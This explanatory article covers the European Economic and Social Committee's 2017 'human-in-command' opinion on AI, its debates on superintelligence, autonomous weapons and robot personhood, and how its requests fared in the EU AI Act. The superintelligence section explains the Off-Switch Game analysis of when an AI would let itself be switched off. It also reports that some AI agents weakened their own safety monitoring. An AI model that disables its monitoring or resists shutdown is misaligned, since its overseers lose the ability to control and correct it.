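# The European Economic and Social Committee and its "human-in-command" opinion on artificial intelligence

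## How the committee works and how it came to write about AI

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body of the European Union in which employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations comment on EU policy. The Treaty of Rome created it in 1957, and it meets in Brussels. It cannot make or block laws. It mainly produces opinions, which are formal texts of advice that its members adopt by vote.

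On 31 May 2017 the committee adopted an opinion on artificial intelligence (AI), drafted by the Dutch lawyer Catelijne Muller. Its best-known demand was a "human-in-command" approach, in which people keep control of AI systems at all times and decide whether, when and how to use them. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. How much weight an opinion carries before the Commission proposes a law depends on who writes it, how it gets through the committee, and what the EU institutions have to do once they receive it.

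### Members and legal standing

The committee has 329 members and meets in plenary nine times a year, according to the European Commission's *Relations with Consultative Committees*. Larger countries get more seats. Germany, France and Italy have 24 each, and Malta has five. Each government proposes members, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopts the list after consulting the Commission. Article 302 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, reproduced in the *Rules of Procedure of the European Economic and Social Committee* (2019), sets this procedure and a renewable five-year term.

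Members work in three groups. Group I represents employers, Group II represents workers, and Group III represents the rest of organised civil society, which the treaty describes only loosely. Employers' organisations and trade unions, which the EU calls the "social partners", therefore have two of the three groups. Under the EESC's *Rules of Procedure and Code of Conduct* (2022), members are not bound by any instructions, and the presidency rotates among the groups every two and a half years.

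Under Article 13 of the Treaty on European Union, quoted in the EESC's *About* (2010), the committee assists the Parliament, the Council and the Commission "in an advisory capacity". In some policy fields the treaties require the institutions to consult it on draft laws, but the institutions do not have to follow its advice. They can also set a deadline and proceed without an opinion if the committee misses it.

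An opinion can start in three ways. An institution can refer a proposal to the committee for comment, an institution can ask for an exploratory opinion before it has drafted anything, or the committee can take up a subject on its own initiative. The EESC's *Our work* (2017) puts the yearly output at 160 to 190 texts, including evaluation and information reports. Of these, 70% are referrals, 21% are own-initiative and 9% are exploratory, the last mostly requested by the country that holds the EU presidency. *The EU's advisory bodies* (2026), by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, counts 1,015 opinions from 2019 to 2024, or about 169 a year.

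### The AI opinion from proposal to vote

The AI opinion (file number INT/806) was an own-initiative text, meaning that no EU institution had asked for it. The rules described here date from May 2022. The committee produced the opinion under an earlier edition, but the dates on its title page show the same stages.

The bureau, a steering body that includes the committee's president and the heads of the groups and sections, proposes subjects for own-initiative opinions, and the plenary assembly of all members decides on them. For the AI opinion, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition in the EU's Official Journal, attributes the decision of 22 September 2016 to the plenary, while the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the committee's web page on the opinion, attributes it to the bureau. The difference matters little because both bodies take part in the procedure.

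The bureau then hands the subject to a section, a standing subcommittee for one policy area. AI went to the section for the single market, production and consumption. A section's president appoints the rapporteur, the member who drafts the opinion and steers it through the committee, and a study group of 6 to 24 members. These appointments are based on names that the three group presidents have agreed, and each of the three groups gets an equal number of places. Study groups never vote. The rapporteur listens to the members and writes a draft that incorporates their contributions. The committee calls this search for consensus "dynamic compromise". It lets unions and employers do much of their bargaining before any vote.

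Rapporteurs may also bring in an outside expert. The European Court of Auditors found that experts had worked on 28 of a sample of 30 EESC opinions. The experts receive allowances and travel costs but no fee. The auditors objected that the committee has no transparent criteria for choosing them, which could allow bias.

Next the section debates the draft, votes on amendments and adopts a text. It adopted the AI draft on 4 May 2017. The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch version from that stage, has a blank for the date of plenary approval. The plenary followed on 31 May. In plenary, members vote first on amendments and then on the whole document. A simple majority of the votes for and against decides, so abstentions are not counted.

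*Livestream* (Perlongo, 2017), a notice published on the robotics site Robohub on the day of the vote, predicted conflicting views, above all on legal personality for robots, a status under which a robot or AI system could itself hold legal duties and be liable for damage. The opinion opposed this status. The plenary adopted the opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. Members could vote for the opinion even if they disliked part of it, so the tally is good evidence of broad support for the text but much weaker evidence of support for any single demand in it.

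Members who reject the whole direction of an opinion can submit a counter-opinion, a set of amendments that the bureau recognises as a generally divergent view. If it wins a majority in plenary, it replaces the section's text. If it loses but gets at least a quarter of the votes cast, the committee must append it to the opinion. The EESC reported that its 2025 opinion on AI at work had a counter-opinion attached. In the final vote on the 2017 AI opinion, less than 2% of the votes were against, excluding abstentions.

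The AI opinion took 251 days from the decision to write it to the plenary vote. Referrals took an average of 97 days in 2019 and 120 in 2024, according to the European Court of Auditors. But referrals usually come with an outside deadline, typically three months when Parliament sends them, while own-initiative opinions like this one do not.

### Among the first EU bodies, after Parliament

The EESC was among the first EU bodies to take a position on AI, though Parliament had begun earlier. In June 2016 STOA, Parliament's panel for technology assessment, published a foresight study on robotics. The committee decided to write its opinion three months later, and the opinion relies on STOA for a list of six areas of EU law that might need revision. Parliament adopted its recommendations on civil law rules for robotics on 16 February 2017 (European Parliament, 2019), before Muller's draft had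 reached the section. The Commission also wrote about AI in its May 2017 review of digital policy.

The committee's opinion had a wider scope than Parliament's resolution, which concerned robots and civil law. The opinion covered eleven areas in which AI raises problems for society, including privacy, work, education and warfare.

### What happens to an opinion afterwards

The committee sends its opinions to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The AI opinion took up nine pages of the Official Journal of 31 August 2017, according to the publication record for EESC (2017). In the *Protocol on cooperation* that the European Commission and the EESC signed in October 2022, the Commission undertakes to give reasons for following or not following the committee's suggestions, including those in own-initiative opinions. The Commission can therefore turn down every suggestion as long as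 it explains why. An earlier protocol, of February 2012, was in force when the AI opinion appeared.

In *Consultative committees in the European Union*, Panke, Hönnige and Gollub (2015) studied how much influence the EESC and its sister body for regions and cities, the Committee of the Regions, can have when they can give opinions but cannot vote. They found that the committees face several obstacles. One is that EU legislators do not always read the opinions, and so are often unaware of what the committees propose (Hönnige and Panke, 2016). The committees have a better chance of influence when they actively promote their positions beyond the formal procedure.

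Lateness is another obstacle. Between 2019 and 2024 the EESC received 336 referrals on which the treaties required its opinion, and it delivered 239 of those opinions (71%) within the institutions' deadlines. The committee told the European Court of Auditors that it gives priority to delivering opinions in time for the vote in the responsible parliamentary committee, which it did in 84% of cases. The auditors applied a stricter standard. They considered the best time to be around the first debate in the parliamentary committee, and the opinions on six of the twelve referrals they examined closely missed it.

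The EESC does not know how often its advice ends up in law. Its rules require the bureau to examine the follow-up to opinions every six months, but the auditors found no standard reporting system across the committee, which mostly counts outputs such as opinions and media mentions. The auditors' evidence of influence was limited to an annex of own-initiative opinions that had "potentially" contributed to changes in legislation.

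Politicians have criticised the committee more bluntly. Devex's *EU civil society body struggles for influence* reports that in 2020 Katharina Willkomm, a liberal member of the German parliament, complained that her government could not give one example of the committee's usefulness. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, called it a "zombie committee". The Irish Times article *Can an Irish official revive EU’s ‘zombie committee’?* said that the committee issued opinions after the debate had moved on, and that its cost had reached €142.5 million in 2020. The auditors' figures since 2019 suggest that the complaint about late opinions applies to a minority of referrals.

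Some members of the European Parliament proposed abolishing the committee in 2023. Brussels Signal's *Decades old EU institution should be abolished as useless MEPs say* (2023) includes the complaint that "Nobody asks for these reports and nobody reads them." The first half is wrong, since the committee writes seven in ten of its texts in response to a referral, and the second half exaggerates what Hönnige and Panke found. The members also said there was no evidence that any of the committee's 131 opinions from 2020 had influence. The committee has little to show in reply because it does not systematically collect such evidence, though missing records are a poor basis for concluding that the opinions had no influence.

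The committee has responded to criticism mainly by trying to repair the damage. Christa Schweng became president in 2020, after a harassment case had also hurt the committee's reputation, and called for immediate action to rebuild trust inside and outside the institution. In 2026 the committee accepted the auditors' recommendations, as The Brussels Times reported in *Advisory bodies accept audit recommendations to influence EU’s decision-making*. One recommendation is to report results every year, such as how many of its opinions are reflected in legislation, with a target date of December 2027.

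### Muller and the Commission's expert group

Muller's work after the vote looks much like the active promotion that Hönnige and Panke recommend. She had joined the committee as a trade union nominee, and the EESC's press release on the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists her as a member of the Workers' Group. By June 2018 she was chairing a standing EESC study group on AI, separate from the temporary groups that help to draft single opinions. WiredGov reported that she again argued for humans to stay in command at the committee's summit on European AI strategy that month.

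On 9 March 2018, three commissioners announced that the Commission would set up an expert group on AI. Muller welcomed the announcement in a statement in EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*, saying it "fully took on board the requests" of the committee's opinion. Those requests were for a pan-European ethical code, a European AI infrastructure, a check on whether existing laws were fit for AI, and more innovation, especially for the common good. In June she told a reporter that the Commission had taken her suggestions "almost 100% into account" (Solal, 2018, *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*).

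Some evidence supports this. The order of events fits, and the Commission knew of the opinion, which it mentioned in its AI strategy of 25 April 2018. The Commission also planned ethics guidelines for early 2019, similar to the ethical code the committee had wanted. Solal goes further and describes Muller's text as a basis for the strategy, but offers no evidence beyond the interview.

But "fully" is too strong, because the four requests leave out the human-in-command principle, the ban on autonomous weapons and the rejection of legal personality for robots. Announcing an expert group also falls some way short of providing an AI infrastructure. Parliament had asked for ethical rules in robotics a few months before the committee voted, and the Commission cited Parliament's recommendations in the same strategy, so it could have taken the idea from either body or from neither. The opinion and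 the Commission's plans did overlap, but the evidence that the opinion caused the overlap is largely the word of the person who wrote the opinion.

The Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, according to the EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), and Muller was a member. The group wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines, so Muller, who had called for a European code as rapporteur, was now among those drafting one. She also co-founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI.

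The committee made Catelijne Muller rapporteur again in 2020, for its opinion on the Commission's white paper on AI, and in 2021, for its opinion on the proposed AI Act. *EESC approves Catelijne Muller’s Opinion on the EU AI Act* reports that the committee adopted the AI Act opinion on 22 September 2021. It cites an announcement by ALLAI, which Muller co-founded, that an "overwhelming majority" supported the text.

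## What the 2017 opinion argued

The EESC tried to cover nearly all the ways AI might affect society, and listed eleven areas: ethics, safety, privacy, transparency and explainability, work, education and skills, inequality and inclusion, law and regulation, governance and democracy, warfare, and superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human ability across intellectual tasks. Most get only a few paragraphs. The committee worried, for example, about AI products that aim to influence children, and about training data that carry the prejudices of a field made up mostly of young white men.

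Much of this is hard to object to. The opinion's more contestable positions are its human-in-command principle, its treatment of superintelligence, its support for a ban on autonomous weapons, and its rejection of legal personality for robots.

### Human-in-command

The human-in-command principle covers both control over AI systems that are already running and the earlier choice of whether and how to use them. In the EESC's press release, Muller described an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". She said people "can and should also be in command of if, when and how" AI enters their daily lives, including whether they want a machine to provide care or make medical decisions.

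The opinion states the first part, human control, much more clearly than the second, the choice about use. Its definition of human-in-command covers only control and responsible, safe and useful development. The choice about use appears in a passage on transparency, where the committee wanted rules on which decisions AI may and may not take and when a person should have to step in. It did not say who should write those rules. In June 2018, Muller partly explained where the limits should lie, telling Solal that humans should decide wherever the risk is high and that a machine may decide elsewhere if a human can explain the reasons for its decision.

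Even the first part is loosely worded. The EESC's section wrote in one passage of the Dutch draft that people will keep control at all times, and in another that they will be able to keep it. An override button that nobody presses satisfies the second wording but arguably not the first. The demand was not new either. Three months earlier, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) had called it essential that humans "have control over intelligent machines at all times".

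The High-Level Expert Group distinguished three forms of human oversight in its 2019 ethics guidelines. "Human-in-the-loop" means that people can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. "Human-in-command" means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it in a particular situation.

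Suppose a city wants software to find benefit claims that look fraudulent and stop the payments. With a human in the loop, a caseworker reads each flagged claim and decides before any money stops. With a human on the loop, the software stops payments by itself, but staff help design it, monitor its error rates and the appeals, and can step in. With human-in-command, the city first decides whether to use software for this at all. If it does use software, it decides which claims the software may handle and how much discretion caseworkers keep. It also watches for wider effects, such as people giving up money they are entitled to because they fear an accusation, and it can scrap the system. Human-in-command can include either of the other two arrangements, but putting a caseworker in the loop is not enough to achieve it.

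Something similar happened in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check manually, so there was a human in the loop. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials got no information about why the model had scored a claim as high-risk. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, though the model was only one of the causes.

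Research on human oversight suggests that better information would solve only part of the problem. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies alongside the evidence on how people work with algorithms. It concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate while shielding the agencies and vendors responsible. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a person involved, since a claimant may also want to dispute a decision with someone.

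Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. The experiments found no sign that people followed advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants tested shortly after the benefits scandal did not show this pattern, possibly because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

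These findings count mainly against the first part of human-in-command. "Control at all times" depends on a person who notices mistakes and acts on them, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that from an official with a long queue of flagged claims. The findings count less against the second part, deciding whether and how to use AI. Green himself proposes something close to it, that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and show that the planned oversight works.

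But that part has its own weakness in the word "us". Muller said that "it is up to us to decide" what AI should do. In the benefits case, the city decides, and the claimants, who suffer from the errors, may have no say.

### Superintelligence

The committee was ambivalent about superintelligence. It wrote that the discussion was important but was overshadowing the debate about the effects of existing AI, and it called for a balanced debate without doom scenarios or extreme downplaying. Yet it cited the physicist Stephen Hawking for the view that general AI, which could do any intellectual task a human can, will mean the end of humanity because AI would then develop too fast for people to keep up. This overstates Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that full AI "could" end the human race. The committee also noted that some experts wanted a "kill switch" or reset button for a runaway or superintelligent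 system, but it again recommended a human-in-command approach.

The committee gave no evidence for its claim about overshadowing, and later research suggests otherwise. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, so the committee could still have been right about the attention of politicians and the press in 2017.

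To its credit, the committee addressed superintelligence, and it asked policymakers, companies, unions, scientists and others to watch together for "game-changers". These included striking advances in AI abilities that might be early signs of general AI, and social shocks such as heavy job losses with no new jobs in sight. The request was sensible because people can watch for such advances without first agreeing on how near general AI is. But the committee named no indicators and no body to keep watch, and it did not ask for access to the systems that companies were developing.

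The opinion partly explains how people would keep "control at all times" over ordinary systems. The EESC wanted AI systems put into use only if they met specific safety requirements, including reliability, resistance to hacking, and safe behaviour in the world, even in unfamiliar or critical situations and after further learning. The committee also wanted standards for testing systems, and decisions that people could explain afterwards. Its demand for explainable decisions was largely a hope, since it acknowledged in the same passage that neural networks are often black boxes even to their makers.

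The only safeguard the committee mentioned for superintelligence was a kill switch, which it did not endorse. A switch is useful only if the system lets people press it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical model in which a robot can either act at once or wait and give a person the chance to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know exactly. Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value. If the person allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone as long as it is unsure about U. Once it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and that reason disappears. So even with a person who never misjudges, control depends on what goals developers give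 the system and how sure it is of them, which the committee did not discuss.

The committee cited OpenAI as an example of industry efforts to make AI safe and responsible, but insisted that policymakers could not leave the task to companies. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. The committee had discussed the problem of losing control of AI systems mainly in connection with superintelligence, but it has turned out to affect present-day AI as well.

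### Autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare

In its summary, the committee supported the call by Human Rights Watch and other organisations to ban autonomous weapons. It was more cautious in the longer passage on warfare, where it supported the same call but added that a ban deserved serious study and consideration.

The committee did not define autonomous weapons or give reasons for banning them. One reason follows easily from human-in-command, because a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself makes a decision that most people would want a human to make. The missing definition is a bigger problem, because some defensive systems have to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot, and whether a ban covers them depends on how states define the term.

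The committee welcomed the UN talks on autonomous weapons planned for 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A formal group of government experts first met that November, after cancelling an August session for lack of money. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York. By the end of 2025 states had not agreed on a binding ban. The expert group was working on elements of a possible agreement, which it was due to present to a review conference in November 2026.

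The committee thought the weapons talks were too narrow and should also cover AI in cyberwarfare. States have instead kept cybersecurity in a separate UN process, where they agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum.

### Legal personality for robots

In a resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore several ways of handling damage by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for makers or owners who pay into such a fund. The last option, for "the long run", was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also wrote that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

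The European Parliament has published two different results for the vote. *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), a summary in its legislative database, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Its press release gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, and the German broadcaster DW also reported 396 to 123. Both results are slightly more than three to one, but they are for the whole resolution, so we can't tell from either how many members supported the idea of electronic persons.

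The EESC's main argument against legal personality for robots was that it could weaken deterrence. Liability law makes producers careful because they have to pay when their products cause harm, and that pressure could disappear if the robot became liable instead. In a position paper, the EESC (2019) repeated that legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". The committee also saw a moral hazard, since people take bigger risks when someone else bears the cost. It feared misuse of the legal form as well, for instance by a company shifting its liability to a robot that had no money to pay.

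The best case for giving robots legal personhood is that it would help victims get compensation. Suppose a robot goes on learning after its sale and injures someone in a way that nobody could have foreseen. A claim based on fault may fail because no person was careless. A claim under the EU's 1985 product liability directive may also fail because the victim has to prove that the product was defective. Members of the European Parliament argued that traditional rules would then not identify anyone who had to pay. If the robot were an electronic person, listed in a public register and backed by insurance or a fund, the victim would have someone to claim against and money to collect. Personhood would be a legal tool, as it is for companies, and would not require anyone to believe that the robot has feelings or moral duties.

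This also weakens the argument about deterrence. If makers or owners paid the premiums, and insurers charged more for robots with a bad record, careless firms would still bear some of the cost. Personhood could also exist alongside the maker's liability instead of replacing it, and Parliament did not say which it meant. The committee's objection applies more directly to another item on Parliament's list, limited liability for makers who pay into a fund. That could reduce what makers owe even if no robot became an electronic person.

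Insurance would provide nearly all the benefit claimed for making robots legal persons. Parliament's list already contained compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as separate options, and a victim can collect from either without the robot becoming a legal person.

The committee's weakest argument is its rejection of the comparison with companies. It wrote that the comparison fails because a natural person is always ultimately liable for a company. This is wrong as a general statement of law. Shareholders in a limited company normally lose only what they invested, and directors are personally liable only in certain circumstances. If the company goes bankrupt, there may be no human being who has to pay its victims.

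More than 200 experts made a better version of the point in an open letter to the Commission. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reports their argument that a legal person needs natural persons behind it to represent and direct it. This is true of companies even when nobody behind them is personally liable, but the law could meet the objection by requiring a human representative for each robot. The committee could have made a stronger argument from company law. Firms can already place risky activities in subsidiaries with few assets, and electronic persons would give them another way to do it.

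Other opponents had different reasons. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, thought existing principles of EU law were sufficient and rejected robot personhood for at least the next 10 to 15 years. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, objected that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, not just technical autonomy. This is a serious objection to treating robots as moral agents, but a weak one against personhood as an accounting device.

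The EU did not adopt the idea of legal personality for robots. The Commission's own liability experts found it unnecessary, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* (January 2020). The European Parliament then dropped the idea too. In its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), members voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for liability rules for the operators of AI systems and a revision of the product liability directive, and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

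The revised directive became law in 2024 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, from the centre-left S&D Group in Parliament, describes right-wing resistance to covering all types of software. Makers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and courts can consider whether a product is able to keep learning after it is sold. When technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume one if the victim can show that it is likely. These rules address much of the problem Parliament raised in 2017 and leave liability with companies and people, as the committee wanted.

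The other half of the plan was an AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 to help victims with claims based on fault. The EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* supported the proposal but asked for clearer legal definitions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The product liability directive fills only part of the gap, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. Someone whose benefits stopped because of a faulty fraud detection system would still have to rely mainly on national law.

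## What the committee asked of EU AI policy and what became law

### The opinions of 2018 to 2020

After 2017 the committee mostly responded to the Commission's AI plans. In a 2018 opinion, the committee broadly supported "AI for Europe", the Commission's first AI strategy, and asked for more training so that ordinary workers and consumers would benefit too.

The 2019 opinion "Building trust in human-centric AI" dealt with the High-Level Expert Group's voluntary ethics guidelines. The committee proposed a certificate for trustworthy AI, which an independent body would issue after testing a product. It later asked for something similar in the AI Act.

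In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper that suggested binding rules, mainly for AI used both in a high-risk sector and in a risky way. The committee replied in July that this double test would leave gaps. One example was political advertising on Facebook, because advertising is not an obviously dangerous sector but false stories can still affect an election. The committee also called for a ban on biometric recognition, such as face recognition, when used for surveillance or to track, assess or categorise people's behaviour or emotions.

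In practice, the Commission answered with its AI Act proposal of April 2021. The proposal replaced the double test with a list of high-risk uses, which partly addressed the first complaint. The Commission also proposed banning police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions, but this was much less than the committee wanted.

### Two objections to the AI Act proposal

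The committee adopted its opinion on the proposal on 22 September 2021, by 225 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to the German edition of the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021). Parliament had referred the proposal three and a half months earlier, and neither Parliament nor the Council would settle its position until long afterwards, so none of the committee's requests failed because they came too late.

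The opinion welcomed the proposal's aims and its focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. Its main objections concerned high-risk AI systems, which the proposal would allow on the market if they met requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

The first objection was that a system could meet all the requirements and still do harm. The committee discussed software that police use to estimate whether someone is a criminal risk, based on traits the person shares with convicted criminals, such as address, income or the behaviour of relatives. Better data may make the score more accurate, but police would still suspect the person because of what other people had done. The committee therefore wanted a rule for cases where an assessment before sale showed that the requirements would not reduce the risk enough.

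The committee also wanted to add five requirements from the ethics guidelines to the proposal: human agency, privacy, fairness, explainability, and social and environmental well-being. The European Commission replied that the proposal already covered much of this under other headings, and that data protection and anti-discrimination law covered more. It had found well-being too hard to turn into duties that authorities could enforce.

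The objection is sound, though the committee overlooked a partial answer in the proposal. National authorities could order changes to a system, or its withdrawal, if it met every requirement but still posed a risk. This power is now in Article 82 of the Act, but it applies only once a system is on the market. Article 27, which Parliament pushed for, comes closer to the committee's request by requiring public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. However, it sets no level of harm at which they must abandon the plan. On the crime example, lawmakers went further and banned predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits.

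The committee's second objection was that the high-risk list could make practices seem normal and legitimate when they were still controversial and had little or no benefit for society. It especially criticized software that watches students for signs of cheating during online exams, calling it highly invasive and short of scientific support.

Listing a practice as high-risk does not make it legal. The proposal stated that other EU and national laws still decided whether a use was lawful, and the final Act has a similar recital. Taking a practice off the list would also free it from the requirements unless lawmakers banned it, so the objection is an argument for more bans. The objection is plausible as a prediction about how companies and schools will behave, but it is hard to test. The final Act's high-risk list includes exam monitoring, so the Act allows schools to use it if the system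 meets the requirements.

### Decisions reserved to people

The committee's most distinctive request, based on its human-in-command principle, was for the Act to keep certain decisions for people, especially in justice, policing, social services, healthcare, housing, financial services, employment and education. In the opinion, it criticised the proposal for assuming that AI could largely take over human decisions once a system met the requirements. The request was the first of four main recommendations in the speech published as the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholder Summit*.

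The request was too vague to write into law. "Certain decisions" in financial services could mean refusing someone a mortgage or blocking a suspicious card payment, which a bank has to do within seconds. The committee said it meant decisions with an ethical side and legal or social effects. That describes a mortgage refusal fairly well, but it could also describe a blocked payment.

The Commission refused, saying that laws for each sector normally set such limits, such as the rule that only a judge can issue a judgment. This is a good answer for courts, but housing and social services may have no comparable rule. EU data protection law gives people some protection against decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them, but it allows exceptions, for instance when a contract requires the decision or the person has consented.

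The Act relies instead on human oversight. Under Article 14, providers, meaning the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, must design them so that people can oversee them. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
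- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules are more specific than the 2017 opinion about what human control requires, but they require less than human-in-command. A city that uses software to stop suspicious benefit payments must have someone who can override it. Articles 14 and 26 don't require that person to decide each case, and they don't address whether the city should use the software at all. Article 27 requires the city to consider the consequences before using the software, but leaves the choice to the city.

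The Act reserves a few decisions more firmly for humans. Police may not rely solely on a remote biometric identification match to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. For most such systems, two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to a recital, humans must also still make the final decisions in court.

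### The requests and the final Act

The Commission replied to the opinion point by point and rejected nearly all of its main requests. The AI Act adopted in 2024, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, is closer to the committee's position than that reply was. The article numbers in the table refer to the adopted text.

| The committee's request | The Commission's reply | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition of AI:** delete the annex listing AI techniques and change the wording | No. The annex gives legal certainty | No annex. AI is a system that "infers" how to generate outputs (Article 3(1)) |
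| **Social scoring:** ban it for private organisations too | No. Public authorities have special power, and their scoring can affect a whole population | The ban covers private organisations, but only for scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment (Article 5(1)(c)) |
| **Biometric and emotion recognition:** ban nearly all of it, in public and private spaces | No. Data protection law already limits it, and some uses help people, such as the blind | Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, on inferring traits such as race or beliefs from biometrics, and on live police identification in public, all with exceptions (Article 5(1)(f) to (h)) |
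| **Third-party conformity assessment:** require it for all high-risk AI | No. There are too few qualified bodies, and it could be disproportionate | Providers check most listed uses themselves. Outside checks apply to some biometric systems and many regulated products (Article 43) |
| **Complaints and redress:** create a procedure for people and organisations harmed by AI | No new procedure. Existing laws provide remedies | A right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and to get an explanation of some decisions (Article 86), but no new right to compensation |
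| **Decisions reserved to humans:** name decisions that AI may not take | No. Sector laws normally do this | No general list. Human oversight (Article 14) and limits on acting on biometric matches alone (Articles 5(3) and 26(10)) |

The committee was right to object to defining AI by an annex of techniques, but its own definition was too broad. It covered software that automatically generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by humans. Without the annex, that could include an ordinary payroll program. The final wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), avoids much of this problem by requiring that the system infer how to produce its output. It also drops the committee's condition that humans define the goals. Lawmakers followed the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development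 (OECD) more closely than the committee's.

The committee got a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, two of the places where people are least free to refuse it. A shop may still use cameras to guess its customers' moods if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems and tells customers it is doing so. The Act also defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, so the definition doesn't cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails.

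The committee's clearest defeat was on outside checks. It feared that self-assessment would become a checklist on which companies tick "yes" or "no". The Commission answered that companies would have to document their assessments, that authorities would check systems after they reached the market, and that it could extend outside checks later. There were too few qualified bodies in 2021, but that was a better reason to phase in the checks than to leave most uses out. Self-assessment now depends heavily on national authorities having the staff and expertise to catch bad assessments.

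Under the Act, people can complain to an authority, which must take complaints into account in its work, but complainants are not entitled to a decision or compensation. Consumer organisations can, however, bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

Other organisations made many of the same requests. The committee described its biometric demands as broadly in line with a joint call by the EU's data protection authorities on 21 June 2021. They also wanted all social scoring banned and high-risk AI in general to undergo outside checks, and they criticised the lack of remedies for individuals. In October 2021 BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked for the scoring ban to cover companies and called for stronger consumer rights.

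The committee called for a biometric ban in July 2020, almost a year before the data protection authorities did, so it was not simply copying them. But European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, had called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance two months before the committee. The Council's position of December 2022 extended the scoring ban to private organisations, and Parliament's position of June 2023 added the right to complain and wider bans on emotion recognition. Because so many bodies asked for the same things, a match between the opinion and the Act is little evidence of who persuaded the lawmakers. The proposal for outside checks also failed even though several advisers supported it.

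### General-purpose AI and the Apply AI Strategy

Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. This was one of the largest changes to the proposal, and the committee had not requested it. The committee's 2021 opinion, written more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, does not mention such models.

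The committee's later opinion, "General-purpose AI: way forward after the AI Act", addressed competition as well as safety. The committee worried that a few large companies from outside Europe dominated the market, and it wanted the EU to use its competition powers.

The committee's next opinion was more about using AI than restraining it. On 21 January 2026 it endorsed the Commission's Apply AI Strategy by 212 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The strategy aims to move AI from research into everyday use in companies, especially smaller ones, and in public services. CADE's *EESC supports Commission’s Apply AI Strategy to accelerate AI use in Europe* reports that the committee wanted this to happen faster and more practically, with reliability, trust and inclusive governance as the basis of Europe's approach. The committee had also wanted Europe to develop AI in its 2017 opinion, so this was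 mainly a change of emphasis.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

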